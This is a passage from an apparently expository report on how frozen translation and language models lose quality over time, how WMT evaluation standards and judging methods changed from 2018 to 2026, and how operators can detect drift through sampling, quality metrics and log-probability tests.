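Agarwal and Nenkova's results are imperfect evidence about frozen models because RoBERTa's general training included text from all the test periods, so only the labelled examples were old. They checked this with two older language models whose training text ended before the last batch of product reviews, and scores on those reviews still went up. That is reassuring, but it covers only one task. They also left out questions whose answers change over time, and expected models to get worse on them. Translation includes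 some of these cases, such as a country's new official name.

### Weather, flights, hospitals and shares

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that 91% of models got worse with age. These models forecast numbers and have little in common with machine translation systems, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for AI in general. The researchers applied four standard methods, including a linear model and a small neural network, to 32 datasets. The models predicted the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, delays at four hospital clinics, late departures at 15 airports, and the next day's closing price of 11 shares.

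The experiment simulated deploying a model. The researchers picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and measured the model's error on data from some later time. They divided that error by the model's error at the time of training. They repeated this 20,000 times and plotted the error ratio against the model's age. They observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of method and dataset.

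The 91% share doesn't transfer to translation. The ratio compares a model's later performance with its earlier performance, so it reflects the raw change rather than the ageing gap. A new model might have done just as badly on the later data. The forecasting models also learned from one year of data about one process, such as waiting times at a single clinic, and had no other data to draw on when the process changed. A translation model learns from an enormous range of text, and most of the grammar and vocabulary it needs stays the same from one year to the next. The 91% also counts slow declines and sudden breakdowns alike, so it doesn't measure how fast models lose quality. The 32 datasets come from only four fields, and 15 of them cover airports in the same country.

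In the same paper, the neural network was accurate on one weather dataset for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear model remained accurate for several years. The researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes, so no obvious event explained the breakdown. In other cases, the median error stayed low while individual predictions became much less reliable. An operator who monitors only the average error would miss this. How fast a model loses quality therefore depends on the model as well as on how fast the world changes, and there is little reason to expect the decline to be smooth.

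### Measurements on current large language models

Nobody outside the AI companies can isolate the effects of training year and test year for the large commercial models, because each new version also differs from the last in size, design and training method. An old version's lower score may come from those differences rather than its age. Researchers have had to find substitutes for an up-to-date control model, one that differs from the old model only in having newer training data.

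*LibEvoBench* (2026) tests how well language models write code for many versions of several software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. For functions that change between versions, scores fell by 4.8 points across versions released before a model's training cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores stayed flat for functions that work the same way in every version, so the newer versions were not simply harder in general.

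The paper concludes that scores depend on how much code using a version had accumulated by training time, rather than on the cutoff itself, because a cutoff effect would also have lowered scores for the stable functions. That argument isn't quite convincing, because old examples are enough for a model to use an unchanged function, so those scores would stay flat under either explanation. But the decline before the cutoff does support the paper's conclusion, and so does a test of medical knowledge. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy fell roughly linearly as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop around the cutoff. The Korean neologism studies found a similar decline for words.

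Even a model trained last month has seen little text about the last few months, so its error rate on current material is higher than later models' will be on the same material. The ageing gap compares the old model with this recently trained one, so it understates how much the newness of the material raises the old model's error rate. It is still a fair estimate of how much retraining would reduce errors at that moment.

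The largest losses come from a task that depends almost entirely on having seen particular facts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether language models can tell genuine references to scientific papers from invented ones. In one comparison, four of the nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled genuine references as invented 35 to 62 percentage points more often for papers from 2024 and 2025 than for older papers. The baseline tool bibtex-updater detected invented references about equally well in all periods. However, changing the wording of the request moved the rate of these errors in the models by 10 to 37 points, so the exact size of the loss is unreliable.

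How researchers write the questions can determine whether they find a loss. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had written about scientific papers published over 26 months, and found no decline in scores after the models' cutoffs. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-gap questions, scores did decline after the cutoffs. Rewording some existing questions with a language model, without changing the answers, also made a known decline disappear.

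This may be because fill-in-the-gap questions reward a model for having been trained on the exact sentence. If so, part of the "ageing" in such tests comes from inflated scores on text from before the cutoff. The same could happen in translation if old test sentences and their reference translations are on the web. A translation system could then seem to get worse on new tests because its old scores had overstated its quality.

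A researcher may also put a model in the wrong row of the table because stated cutoff dates are unreliable. *LLMLagBench* found that some were off by months or even years. When asked about events after their cutoffs, small models were also less likely to decline and so more likely to give made-up answers.

Better models don't seem to lose quality more slowly, at least on questions about new events. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper about questions on changing laws, describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster after release. One possible reason is that higher initial accuracy leaves more room for decline.

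A full table of training and test years is possible with models built for the purpose. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, lists several such families, including ChronoGPT, which has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by then. Kocur's own models are an extreme case, trained only on Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The largest needed about 3.1 more bits per byte on vocabulary from after 1918 than on vocabulary from its own period, so it gave each byte of the later words, roughly one letter, about a ninth of the probability it gave each byte of the period words. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap on the same words. This is a large loss after a century, but it doesn't show how fast quality falls in the first year or two, which is what matters to an operator.

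### What follows for translation

None of these experiments measured the ageing gap of a machine translation system. Levenberg, Callison-Burch and Osborne did separate older from newer text in translation experiments in 2010, as Lazaridou and colleagues mention, but they used statistical systems, which preceded today's neural ones. Any estimate of how fast a current translation system loses quality therefore has to come from related tasks.

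Translation resembles the reading test on news articles, where old training data did no harm, in that the source text contains the facts. A model doesn't need to know who the prime minister is to translate a sentence that names her. But it has to produce the words of the translation from what it learned, as it does when summarising or predicting text, and old models did lose quality at both of those tasks. If the two languages share an alphabet, the model can often copy a new name from the source text, but it can't copy the established German term for a new English concept.

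The loss is therefore likely to be concentrated in a minority of sentences. If an old and a new translator do equally well on all the others, the gap is simply

A(s,t) = (share of affected sentences) × (extra failure rate of the old model on them)

The data from Lazaridou and colleagues allow a rough guess at the share of sentences that contain a new word. Their 287 new or newly frequent words appeared 87,636 times in 24,000 news documents, or about one word in 150 given the collection's average document length. At 20 words per sentence, at most 13% of sentences would contain one. If an old translation model failed on an extra 10% of those sentences (an invented figure), its overall failure rate would be 1.3 percentage points higher than an updated model's. If it failed on an extra 30%, close to the difference that Zheng and colleagues found between sentences with and without a neologism,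 the gap would be about 4 points.

Those texts were on average a little over a year newer than the old model's training data, so a loss of a few points in the first year or two is plausible for news. The loss is probably at the lower end of that range, since many of the 287 words are names and the 30% includes difficulties that a new model would have too. For instruction manuals or restaurant reviews, the loss could easily be close to zero. The estimate leaves out old words whose correct translation has changed. It also covers only the ageing gap, so it can't be used to predict whether users will see more errors than before.

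## Why do standards for a good translation change?

The estimate of loss above assumes that people count the same things as errors in both years, but they often don't. Since 2018, researchers have changed who judges translations, how much of a text the judges see, and what a system has to get right. Within months, one system lost its claim to match human translators, although its translations had not changed.

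### Did a machine match human translators in 2018?

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for a system's translations of a test set and their scores for human translations. They used the news test from WMT's 2017 evaluation. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best systems scored level with professional translators and higher than non-professionals.

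The definition has a weakness. Scores can fail to differ because the translations are equally good, or because the test can't detect the difference.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied later that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* Using the translations Microsoft had released, they asked professional translators to choose between a machine version and a human one, shown either a single sentence or a whole article at a time. Some judged how well the English conveyed the Chinese, and others judged only the English.

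| What the judges compared | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning | Whole article | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of the English | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of the English | Whole article | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The professionals had no significant preference on meaning when they saw single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result. They preferred the human version when they saw whole articles, where some faults only become visible across sentences, such as a name that the system translates in two different ways. They preferred the quality of the English in the human version even for single sentences.

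In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and these sentences had started out as English, so translating them back was unusually easy. On the sentences first written in Chinese, human translators did better than Microsoft's system. Toral and colleagues also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and distinguished more sharply between human and machine translations.

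Neither reply set a new standard for translations. A good human translator given the instructions of early 2018 would already have kept a name the same throughout an article. The first test had checked the existing standard badly, because it showed raters too little text at a time and included too many easy sentences. The claim of parity was true for that test but not for news translation in general.

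WMT has since adopted two of these corrections. It requires every source text to be an original rather than a translation, and its judges now see each passage within its document. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) cites Toral's group and later work by Läubli's group to explain the first requirement.

Not everyone thinks context matters so much. Ahrii Kim titled a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* "Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments". That is compatible with the 2018 result, because a few changed judgments can decide a close comparison between two systems. Context probably matters less when one system is much worse than the other.

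### From sentence scores to marked errors

Microsoft's crowd workers used a form of *direct assessment*, WMT's own method at the time. A judge reads a translation and gives it one number from 0 to 100. This is quick, but the number doesn't record what was wrong, and a hurried judge can give a high score to a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

Under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), judges mark each faulty stretch of text, classify the error (as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake, for example) and rate its severity. A formula turns the marks into a score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply MQM to output from the best systems in WMT's 2020 evaluation, in two language pairs and with the whole document in view. Their ranking differed substantially from that of WMT's crowd workers, and they rated human translations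 clearly above machine ones. As in 2018, a closer look at existing translations favored the human translators.

MQM is slow and requires judges who know its categories. *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), which WMT introduced in 2024, is a compromise. As *Beyond Prompts* (2026) explains, judges still mark the faulty stretches, but they don't classify them. The marks help them choose an overall score from 0 to 100. Kocmi and other researchers, who proposed the method, reported that it was faster and cheaper than MQM and just as good.

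MQM and ESA can rank the same translations differently. Suppose one translation contains a single major error and another contains five minor ones. Freitag's group counted a major error as 5 points and a minor error as 1, so the two translations get the same MQM score. But an ESA judge can decide that one wrong dosage in a medical leaflet is far worse than five clumsy phrases. MQM's fixed weights rule out that judgment, but they make scores more consistent.

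WMT still used MQM for two language pairs in 2025, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, and used ESA for the other pairs that people judged. Other researchers want finer distinctions than either method makes. The RATE protocol, which *Beyond Prompts* also describes, has five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

These refinements were made partly because the older methods no longer separated the best systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) looked at eight entries from a sample of WMT's 2024 data. The official ESA scores divided them into only two statistically distinct groups, one of which contained seven of the eight. The small sample partly explains this, but the full data set added only one more group, which set the human reference translation apart. The systems' ranking also depended on the scoring method. Some machine translations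 now beat the human reference on accuracy.

### Harder texts in 2025

The subtitle of WMT's 2025 findings paper is "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". To find harder texts, Kocmi and colleagues used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well machines will translate it. They scored every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the documents with the worst average scores. Then they removed by hand any that were difficult only because the text was garbled. They applied the method to news, speech and social media, where they had enough material to choose from. For English news, they also used only opinion pieces, because columnists tend to write in a more complex style than reporters.

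Participants submitted 36 of the 60 systems in the evaluation, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. People judged translations in 15 language pairs. The top group for each pair consisted of the systems that no other system significantly beat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 pairs, and the human reference translations were in it for only 6.

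The result doesn't show that machines now translate better than people in the other nine, because a reference is the work of particular translators on a particular job, and better translators might have done better. But it is some evidence against the suspicion that evaluators raise the bar just to keep humans in front. The organisers had picked texts that a model had predicted machines would translate badly, which should have helped the human translators if it helped anyone.

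Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in every language pair but one, yet human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems. It was still the strongest entry in the category for smaller, openly available models. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), released in August with the automatic results, had already warned of a possible bias towards systems that produce several candidate translations and use an automatic scorer to choose among them. A similar scorer will then tend to overrate the chosen version.

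### What WMT asked for in 2026

In 2026 the task itself changed, and ignoring an instruction became a translation error. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that instructions could cover more than formality, such as by supplying a glossary or asking for a valid file that software can read, in a format such as HTML or JSON. WMT (2026) also planned to test whether a system could reproduce a writer's "yuhuuuuuu" when asked to.

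One participant asked whether an instruction could require a system to turn a film review into a ranked list of recommendations. In a public reply, *Re: Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites* (2026), Tom Kocmi answered that it could not, because the task was still meant to test translation. The instructions could, however, tell a system not to translate hashtags or not to reproduce mistakes in the source text. The judges would see the same instructions as the systems.

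WMT also made more use of pictures and video. For spoken texts, systems received the original video and an automatic transcript that contained errors, while the judges worked from the video alone, so a faithful translation of a misheard word counts as an error. For social media posts, the judges could consult screenshots, which WMT had begun supplying in 2025, partly because human translators had asked for them.

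This material makes up most of the 2026 test. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) covered 16 of the language pairs and found that 2,706 of the 3,277 documents came with a video or screenshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshot. Speech and online chat are difficult in other ways too, so the missing picture or sound can't explain the whole difference. But people translating from scratch, who were tested on a smaller set of texts and languages, scored almost the same on spoken texts (83.4) as on the rest (83.8).

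The organisers also changed the judging, which WMT listed among the largest changes of the year. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the new method, *contrastive* ESA, in which a judge marks and scores several translations of the same document side by side. This helps because annotators disagree so much about scores. *Hy-MT3* reports that the ten annotators in the Hunyuan team's experiment picked the translation that experts preferred in only 54.7% of pairs on average. When each judge scores all the competing versions, it no longer matters if one judge scores everything 15 points lower than another.

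When people score translations side by side, a translation might look worse next to an excellent one than it would alone, so an ESA score from 2026 may not be comparable to one from 2025.

### When the reference is an edited machine translation

Translators who produced references for the 2026 test were encouraged to correct a machine's draft, and many language pairs had no human reference at all. This saves money, but an editor usually leaves acceptable wording alone, so a reference made by correcting a draft can stay close to the machine's phrasing. A system that phrases things similarly then has an advantage when software compares its output with the reference.

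Kanojia and colleagues built reference translations without human translators. Seven models translated each document, some using several prompts. Automatic scorers picked the best version, and a language model repaired a few of the weakest. The team then ranked systems by how much their wording overlapped with these references. Some texts also had a translation made from scratch by a human. On those texts, this ranking agreed with human judges' ranking about as well as a ranking based on the human translation did. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.82 respectively, where 1 means an identical order.

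The one exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had the highest overlap with the machine-made references of any system, but human judges ranked it eighth. GPT-5.5 had written 23% of those references itself.

An automatic judge can also rate edited drafts higher than a person would. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic judge to rank the entries in 21 language pairs. Machine drafts edited by humans had an average rank of 1.3, while translations that humans wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5. The paper suggests that the edited versions may be more polished, or that the automatic judge may be too tolerant of translations that follow the structure of the source and too harsh on freer ones.

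The human scores support the second explanation. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis, human judges ranked the translations written from scratch first, although they marked more errors in these than in the edited versions (1.22 per segment against 0.81). Slightly fewer of the errors were major (0.30 per segment against 0.36). An automatic judge that mainly counts errors would reverse that order. This is only suggestive, though, because the human and automatic rankings don't cover the same languages.

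### Who came first in 2026?

The conference programme published by Machine Translate lists the official findings paper as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Dynamic" refers to a way of sampling texts that let the organisers plan for people to judge every system except obviously broken ones. After the trouble in 2025, they decided not to publish an automatic ranking beforehand.

Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the rankings from the human scores that WMT released, and found that the order of the systems depends on a choice that seems merely procedural. The release covers 48 systems, and judges had marked 561,481 stretches of text as faulty, about half of them as major errors. The team ranked the 44 systems that appear in their 16 language pairs.

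| Entry | Rank when every segment counts equally | Rank when every document counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Human editing of a machine's draft | 8 | 2 |
| The team's machine-made references | 13 | 20 |

Speech made up 20% of the team's scored segments but 66% of their documents, because a spoken document is always a single segment, whereas a software document averaged about 25. If documents count equally, the ranking mostly reflects performance on speech. The release doesn't state whether the official score weights documents or segments equally, and neither method is wrong. Someone who translates software menus should care about a different ranking from someone who subtitles videos.

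Human translators' first place is also weak evidence that they beat the best systems, because only six of the 16 pairs had any human translations. The humans' average therefore comes from different languages and texts than the average for most systems. The team's own entry allows a fairer comparison, because judges scored it alongside both groups. It trailed the human translations from scratch by 5.7 points on the segments they shared. It trailed the average of the six strongest systems by 5.9 points across all 16 pairs, and by about 5.3 points on the six pairs with human translations. This suggests that the human translators and the best systems were roughly level.

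The texts, languages, instructions, judging method and systems all changed after 2025, so the results can't show whether human translators did better or worse against the systems than before. WMT also gave its translators a new brief, so even the human translations were made to a different standard.

### Three reasons why the standard changes

#### Judges notice finer errors

When half the sentences in a translation are garbled, few readers complain that the tone is slightly too formal. Once the serious errors are gone, readers notice the smaller ones and start to count them.

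Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in *Who Validates the Validators?* and called it *criteria drift*. They asked nine software practitioners to grade a language model's output while working out criteria for good output. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they partly discover those criteria by grading. The participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted criteria they had already written.

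The study involved few people and no translation, but it shows that a judge's standards can depend on the outputs they have seen. This is a reason to expect standards to change as systems improve, though not always to become stricter. A judge who has seen many harmless departures from the source might well stop counting them as errors.

The 2018 dispute is weaker evidence for criteria drift than it may seem. Läubli and colleagues changed the verdict on meaning just by showing professional translators more text, so the change can be explained without anyone becoming more demanding over time.

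#### Users put systems to new uses

A person who wants the gist of a foreign news story can overlook a broken web link or an informal "you", but a company that feeds translations straight into its website can't. The instructions in the 2026 test reflect the company's kind of use, as do the 7,344 test cases the Hunyuan team uses to check whether translators preserve code and layout and follow a given style or glossary.

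There is some evidence that real customers want this. On samples from actual use, the team's new model made instruction-following errors in 40% fewer cases than the old one, so some of the requests must have contained instructions. But this doesn't show that people used to make fewer such demands. None of the evaluations described here asked ordinary users whether they had become harder to please. To find out, researchers would have to show the same old translations in different years to users, rather than to paid annotators following a new rulebook, and see whether they accept fewer of them.

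#### Evaluators need to tell systems apart

A test is useless for choosing between translation systems if they all do well on it. When Tencent's Hunyuan team used FLORES-200, an older public test set, four strong models scored between 93.8 and 94.8 out of 100 when translating between English and 31 other languages. Microsoft Translator scored 89.1, 5.7 points behind Tencent's model. On the 2026 WMT test, the same four models scored between 83.7 and 86.9, and Microsoft Translator was 19.1 points behind Tencent's. The WMT test includes different languages, and Tencent used automatic judges for both sets, but the newer test separates the systems more.

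Standards also change because evaluators replace a test once systems do well on it. Researchers look for texts on which systems differ, and they would keep doing so even if every system translated ordinary emails perfectly. This reason has nothing to do with users, and it is the one most likely to make translation look permanently unfinished.

### Is this just moving the goalposts?

One objection is that researchers write a new test each time machines pass the old one, so translation is unfinished only because experts refuse to call it finished.

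The objection is partly right. The WMT tests of 2025 were deliberately hard, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how well a system translates the text people usually send. The risk Rₜ, as defined earlier, is an average over what users actually send at time *t*, and a test made up of the hardest documents estimates something else. The error rate on such a test can rise from one year to the next while users see no change or even an improvement, because the test can get harder faster than the system gets better.

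The 2018 replies checked a requirement that had always existed, and many of the new demands are justified too. If a machine translator damages the code of a hospital's booking page and the page stops working, people are harmed whether or not anyone tested for this in 2018. A stricter standard reflects a need for anyone who relies on the translation and would be worse off if the system failed to meet it. A reader who only wants the gist of the page can reasonably keep the old standard.

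It is harder to decide whether a translation should reproduce "yuhuuuuuu" with the right number of letters. A company that translates chat messages may lose customers if its translations spoil every joke, even if the letter count seems like a puzzle for researchers. Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on the job, which is a good argument against one standard for all translation.

Evaluators can raise the standard without hiding progress if they also keep the old test. They can test new systems on the old texts under the old rules, and have judges rescore old translations under the new rules. The first comparison shows whether systems have improved at the original job, as long as the old texts aren't in the training data. The second shows how much of a fall in scores comes from stricter judging. WMT makes the second comparison possible by publishing the systems' translations along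 with the human judgments. Läubli and colleagues could re-examine the parity claim quickly because Microsoft had also released its translations.

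## How can an operator tell that a deployed system has become worse?

WMT's judges work on texts that the organisers picked for a test. An operator, meaning the company or office that runs a translation system, has to judge it on whatever texts users send. Usually nobody has translated those texts before, so there are no reference translations. The people who rely on the output often can't read the source, so they can miss serious errors, as when a tourist notices that a translated menu is clumsy but not that the word for peanuts is missing.

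Rerunning the release test doesn't show how well a frozen model handles current text, because the model does as well on last year's sentences as it did last year. The operator has to check its output on current text instead. The old test is still useful for detecting changes in the system itself. If the scoring method is the same and the score moves by more than the usual variation between runs, something in the system has changed.

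### What daily use reveals

The signals that are easiest to collect come from the inputs alone. An operator can count how many words in this month's texts never appeared in texts from around the release, and track the mix of languages, topics and sentence lengths. The tokenizer doesn't flag new words, since it can build any word from fragments. A rising count shows that people are sending different text, but much of the rise may be misspellings and other noise, as in the Korean newspapers that Lee and colleagues searched. Counting also misses old words with new senses, such as "iced", and cases where a ministry changes its English name but keeps its name in the source language. Even a real change in the inputs doesn't necessarily mean that the system is doing worse, because the new texts may be easier than the old ones.

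Quality estimation also takes the output into account. The operator watches the average score or the share of translations that score below a threshold. These scores can catch badly broken output, such as an untranslated passage. They are less reliable for fluent errors involving new words. COMETKiwi's scores, for example, agreed only weakly with those of human judges on neologisms.

Some organisations have human translators correct the output before publication. These organisations can measure *post-editing effort*, for example by dividing the number of words an editor changes by the number of words in the text. Changing 3 words out of 20 gives an edit rate of 15%. The editors read both languages, and their corrections show what was wrong. But the rate also rises when the texts are harder or a new editor is fussier, and falls when a deadline is close. Editors also overlook plausible errors,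 and most of what people paste into a free translator never reaches an editor.

User complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but the company couldn't distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late that month. One bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

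So complaints worked better than the company's tests, though they took weeks. They would probably work less well for translation, because a reader who can't check the source has no reason to complain about a fluent mistranslation. One of the company's bugs, by contrast, put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which anyone would notice.

### When the quality metric is out of date

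A learned quality metric is itself a frozen model. Its developers trained it on old translations and the scores people gave them, so it can become outdated in the same ways as a translation system. If it hasn't learned what a new word means, it can't reliably distinguish a right translation of that word from a wrong one. A metric and a translation system trained on text from about the same date may both lack the word, and the metric will then tend to give high scores to the errors the operator is looking for.

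Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Take the earlier example, in which new terms raise the error rate from 5% to 6.8%. Suppose a metric flags 80% of ordinary errors, 20% of errors on new terms, and 5% of correct translations. At release it flags

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75%

of all sentences. A year later, 4.8% of sentences contain an ordinary error and 2.0% contain an error on a new term, so it flags

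0.048 × 80% + 0.020 × 20% + 0.932 × 5% = 8.9%

The error rate has risen by 1.8 percentage points, but the share of flagged sentences has risen by only 0.15 points. If the metric caught errors on new terms as well as it catches other errors, the share would have risen to 10.1%.

The standard for an acceptable translation in a metric's training data can also be out of date. WMT26 (2026) lists the human judgments that developers could use to train metrics for the 2026 evaluation. They include rankings from 2008 to 2015, direct assessment and MQM scores from later years, and ESA scores from 2025. Judges scored single sentences up to 2024, but the 2026 segments contain several. A metric trained mostly on the older data therefore reflects older scoring rules and shorter texts.

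That is a reason to expect metrics to fall behind, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose. The gap between automatic and human rankings at WMT25 isn't good evidence that metrics have become less accurate, because some systems may have ranked higher automatically by choosing their output with a similar metric. A direct test would compare one unchanged metric's scores with human ratings in successive years, on translations of comparable difficulty.

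An operator can run a small version of that test by having people score a fresh sample every few months and checking whether the metric still agrees with them. When the operator replaces the metric, the new one should also score the stored old translations. Otherwise a jump in the scores may come from the new metric rather than the translator. The same precaution applies when the metric is a general language model on somebody else's servers, because the supplier can change the model. WMT26 planned to include two such models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, among its baselines.

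### How many translations do people have to check?

Human review of fresh samples is the most direct check, because bilingual reviewers compare the output with the source. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) calls regular checks of this kind the minimum acceptable safeguard when language models extract information from medical records. The paper offers recommendations rather than an experiment and doesn't cover translation, but its argument also applies to translation, because invented content that reads fluently is hard to spot without the source.

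The trouble is the number of sentences. Let *p₀* be the error rate at release and *p₁* the rate now. To compare the two periods, reviewers need to judge roughly this many sentences from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two samples. Since the difference between the rates is squared, halving it makes the required sample about four times as large.

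For a rise from 5% to 6.8%, the squared sum is 7.85, and the formula gives

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0634) / 0.018² ≈ 2,700

Reviewers would have to judge about 2,700 sentences from each period, or 5,400 in all. If the operator already knew the release-day error rate exactly, about 1,260 new sentences would be enough. These figures assume that errors are independent. Forty sentences that contain the same new word and come from stories about the same event provide much less information than forty unrelated sentences.

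Reviewers can save most of this work by looking where they expect trouble. In the example, the system gets 50% of the sentences with new terms wrong, against 5% of sentences at release. The formula then gives

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.25) / 0.45² ≈ 12

The approximation is rough at this size, because a dozen sentences from the release period would contain only 0.6 errors on average. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, needs only 17 sentences from each period for the same power. With new terms in 4% of traffic, software has to search around 425 current sentences to find 17 that contain one. The release-period sentences can't contain those terms, so they have to be ordinary ones, and some of the difference in error rates may come from new terms being hard to translate at any time.

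Such a sample can reveal only the kind of error it was designed to find. Suppose an update makes the system address customers too informally in a further 3% of all sentences. Seventeen sentences with new terms would contain, on average, about half of one such extra error, and reviewers would have no reason to suspect that the problem was widespread. Detecting that rise, from 5% to 8%, takes about 1,060 randomly chosen sentences from each period. A search for unfamiliar words also misses old words with new senses.

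It makes sense to use both kinds of sample. Patterson and colleagues recommend *stratified sampling*, drawing separately from groups such as clinics or time periods, when the language is likely to differ between them. An operator who samples sentences with new terms separately has to weight the results by each group's share of traffic. Here the weighted error rate is the true 6.8%, while the unweighted rate would be 27.5% if half the sampled sentences contained new terms.

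The same reviewers should judge old and new sentences in mixed order, by one set of rules and without seeing the dates. The comparison then measures distribution shift, and operators won't mistake stricter reviewing for a decline in quality. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce at least one in 46% of years.

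### When the supplier changes the model

Many operators use a *hosted model*, a translation model that runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier may replace or adjust it, so translation quality can change suddenly even when the inputs stay the same.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same tasks. OpenAI had labelled the versions openly, so the paper was comparing known updates. The table gives GPT-4's results in per cent.

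| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Writing code that passed its tests as delivered | 52 | 10 |
| The same code without the text around it | 52 | 70 |
| Putting a yes or no in the requested format | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Answering opinion questions | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Answering questions that require several searches | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6 | 82.4 |

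Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that these results showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many newspaper readers had inferred. A model acquires its capabilities in an expensive first round of training. Suppliers then regularly repeat a cheaper kind of training, which affects which of these capabilities the model displays in response to a given request. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, more of the June programs worked than of the March ones.

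The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that are not prime, and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime". Neither model was working out the answer, so the apparent collapse in accuracy came from the choice of test questions.

The current version of the paper includes 500 non-primes, and the score still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. Both results can be right because the two teams tested different kinds of non-primes. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were divisible by a small number such as 2 or 5, and the March model could recognise those. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March model therefore did something useful on easy cases that the June model didn't do when asked in the same way, but this is weak evidence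 that the June model had lost the ability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the paper's authors, calls it very difficult to say in general whether either OpenAI model was getting better or worse.

The distinction matters to an operator mainly because it affects the repair. If only the behaviour has changed, new instructions may restore the old quality, but customers get the worse output until somebody writes them. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, and warn that products built on a hosted model may break. A translation model that began to introduce each text with "Here is your translation" would still translate well, but the sentence would appear on every page of a customer's website.

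Some differences between runs are normal even when the system has not changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed. An operator needs to know how much translations vary between runs of the same version before treating changed translations as evidence of an update.

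The timing of a change is another clue to its cause. *ChatLog* (2023) retested ChatGPT on fixed tasks every month. Its score on a reading test dropped from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. Results across the tasks were then stable until they shifted noticeably again between June and July. Ageing can't explain a fall on a fixed test, and one would expect sudden changes like these when a supplier installs a new version.

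### One drift test, step by step

Comparing whole answers every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for changes that needs only one token of output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token before producing one, and some suppliers report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These *log probabilities* vary a little between identical requests, partly because servers process several users' requests together, so the test has to check whether a difference is larger than this normal variation.

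1. Send the model the same short prompt, the letter "x", ten times, and record the log probabilities for the first token of each answer. Do the same on a later date.
2. For each token, calculate the average log probability on each date. If a token is missing from one answer's list, use the lowest value in that list.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result *S*.
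4. Put all 20 answers together, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate *S* again for these groups. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real *S*. This share is the *p-value*. If it is below 5%, conclude that the model has changed.

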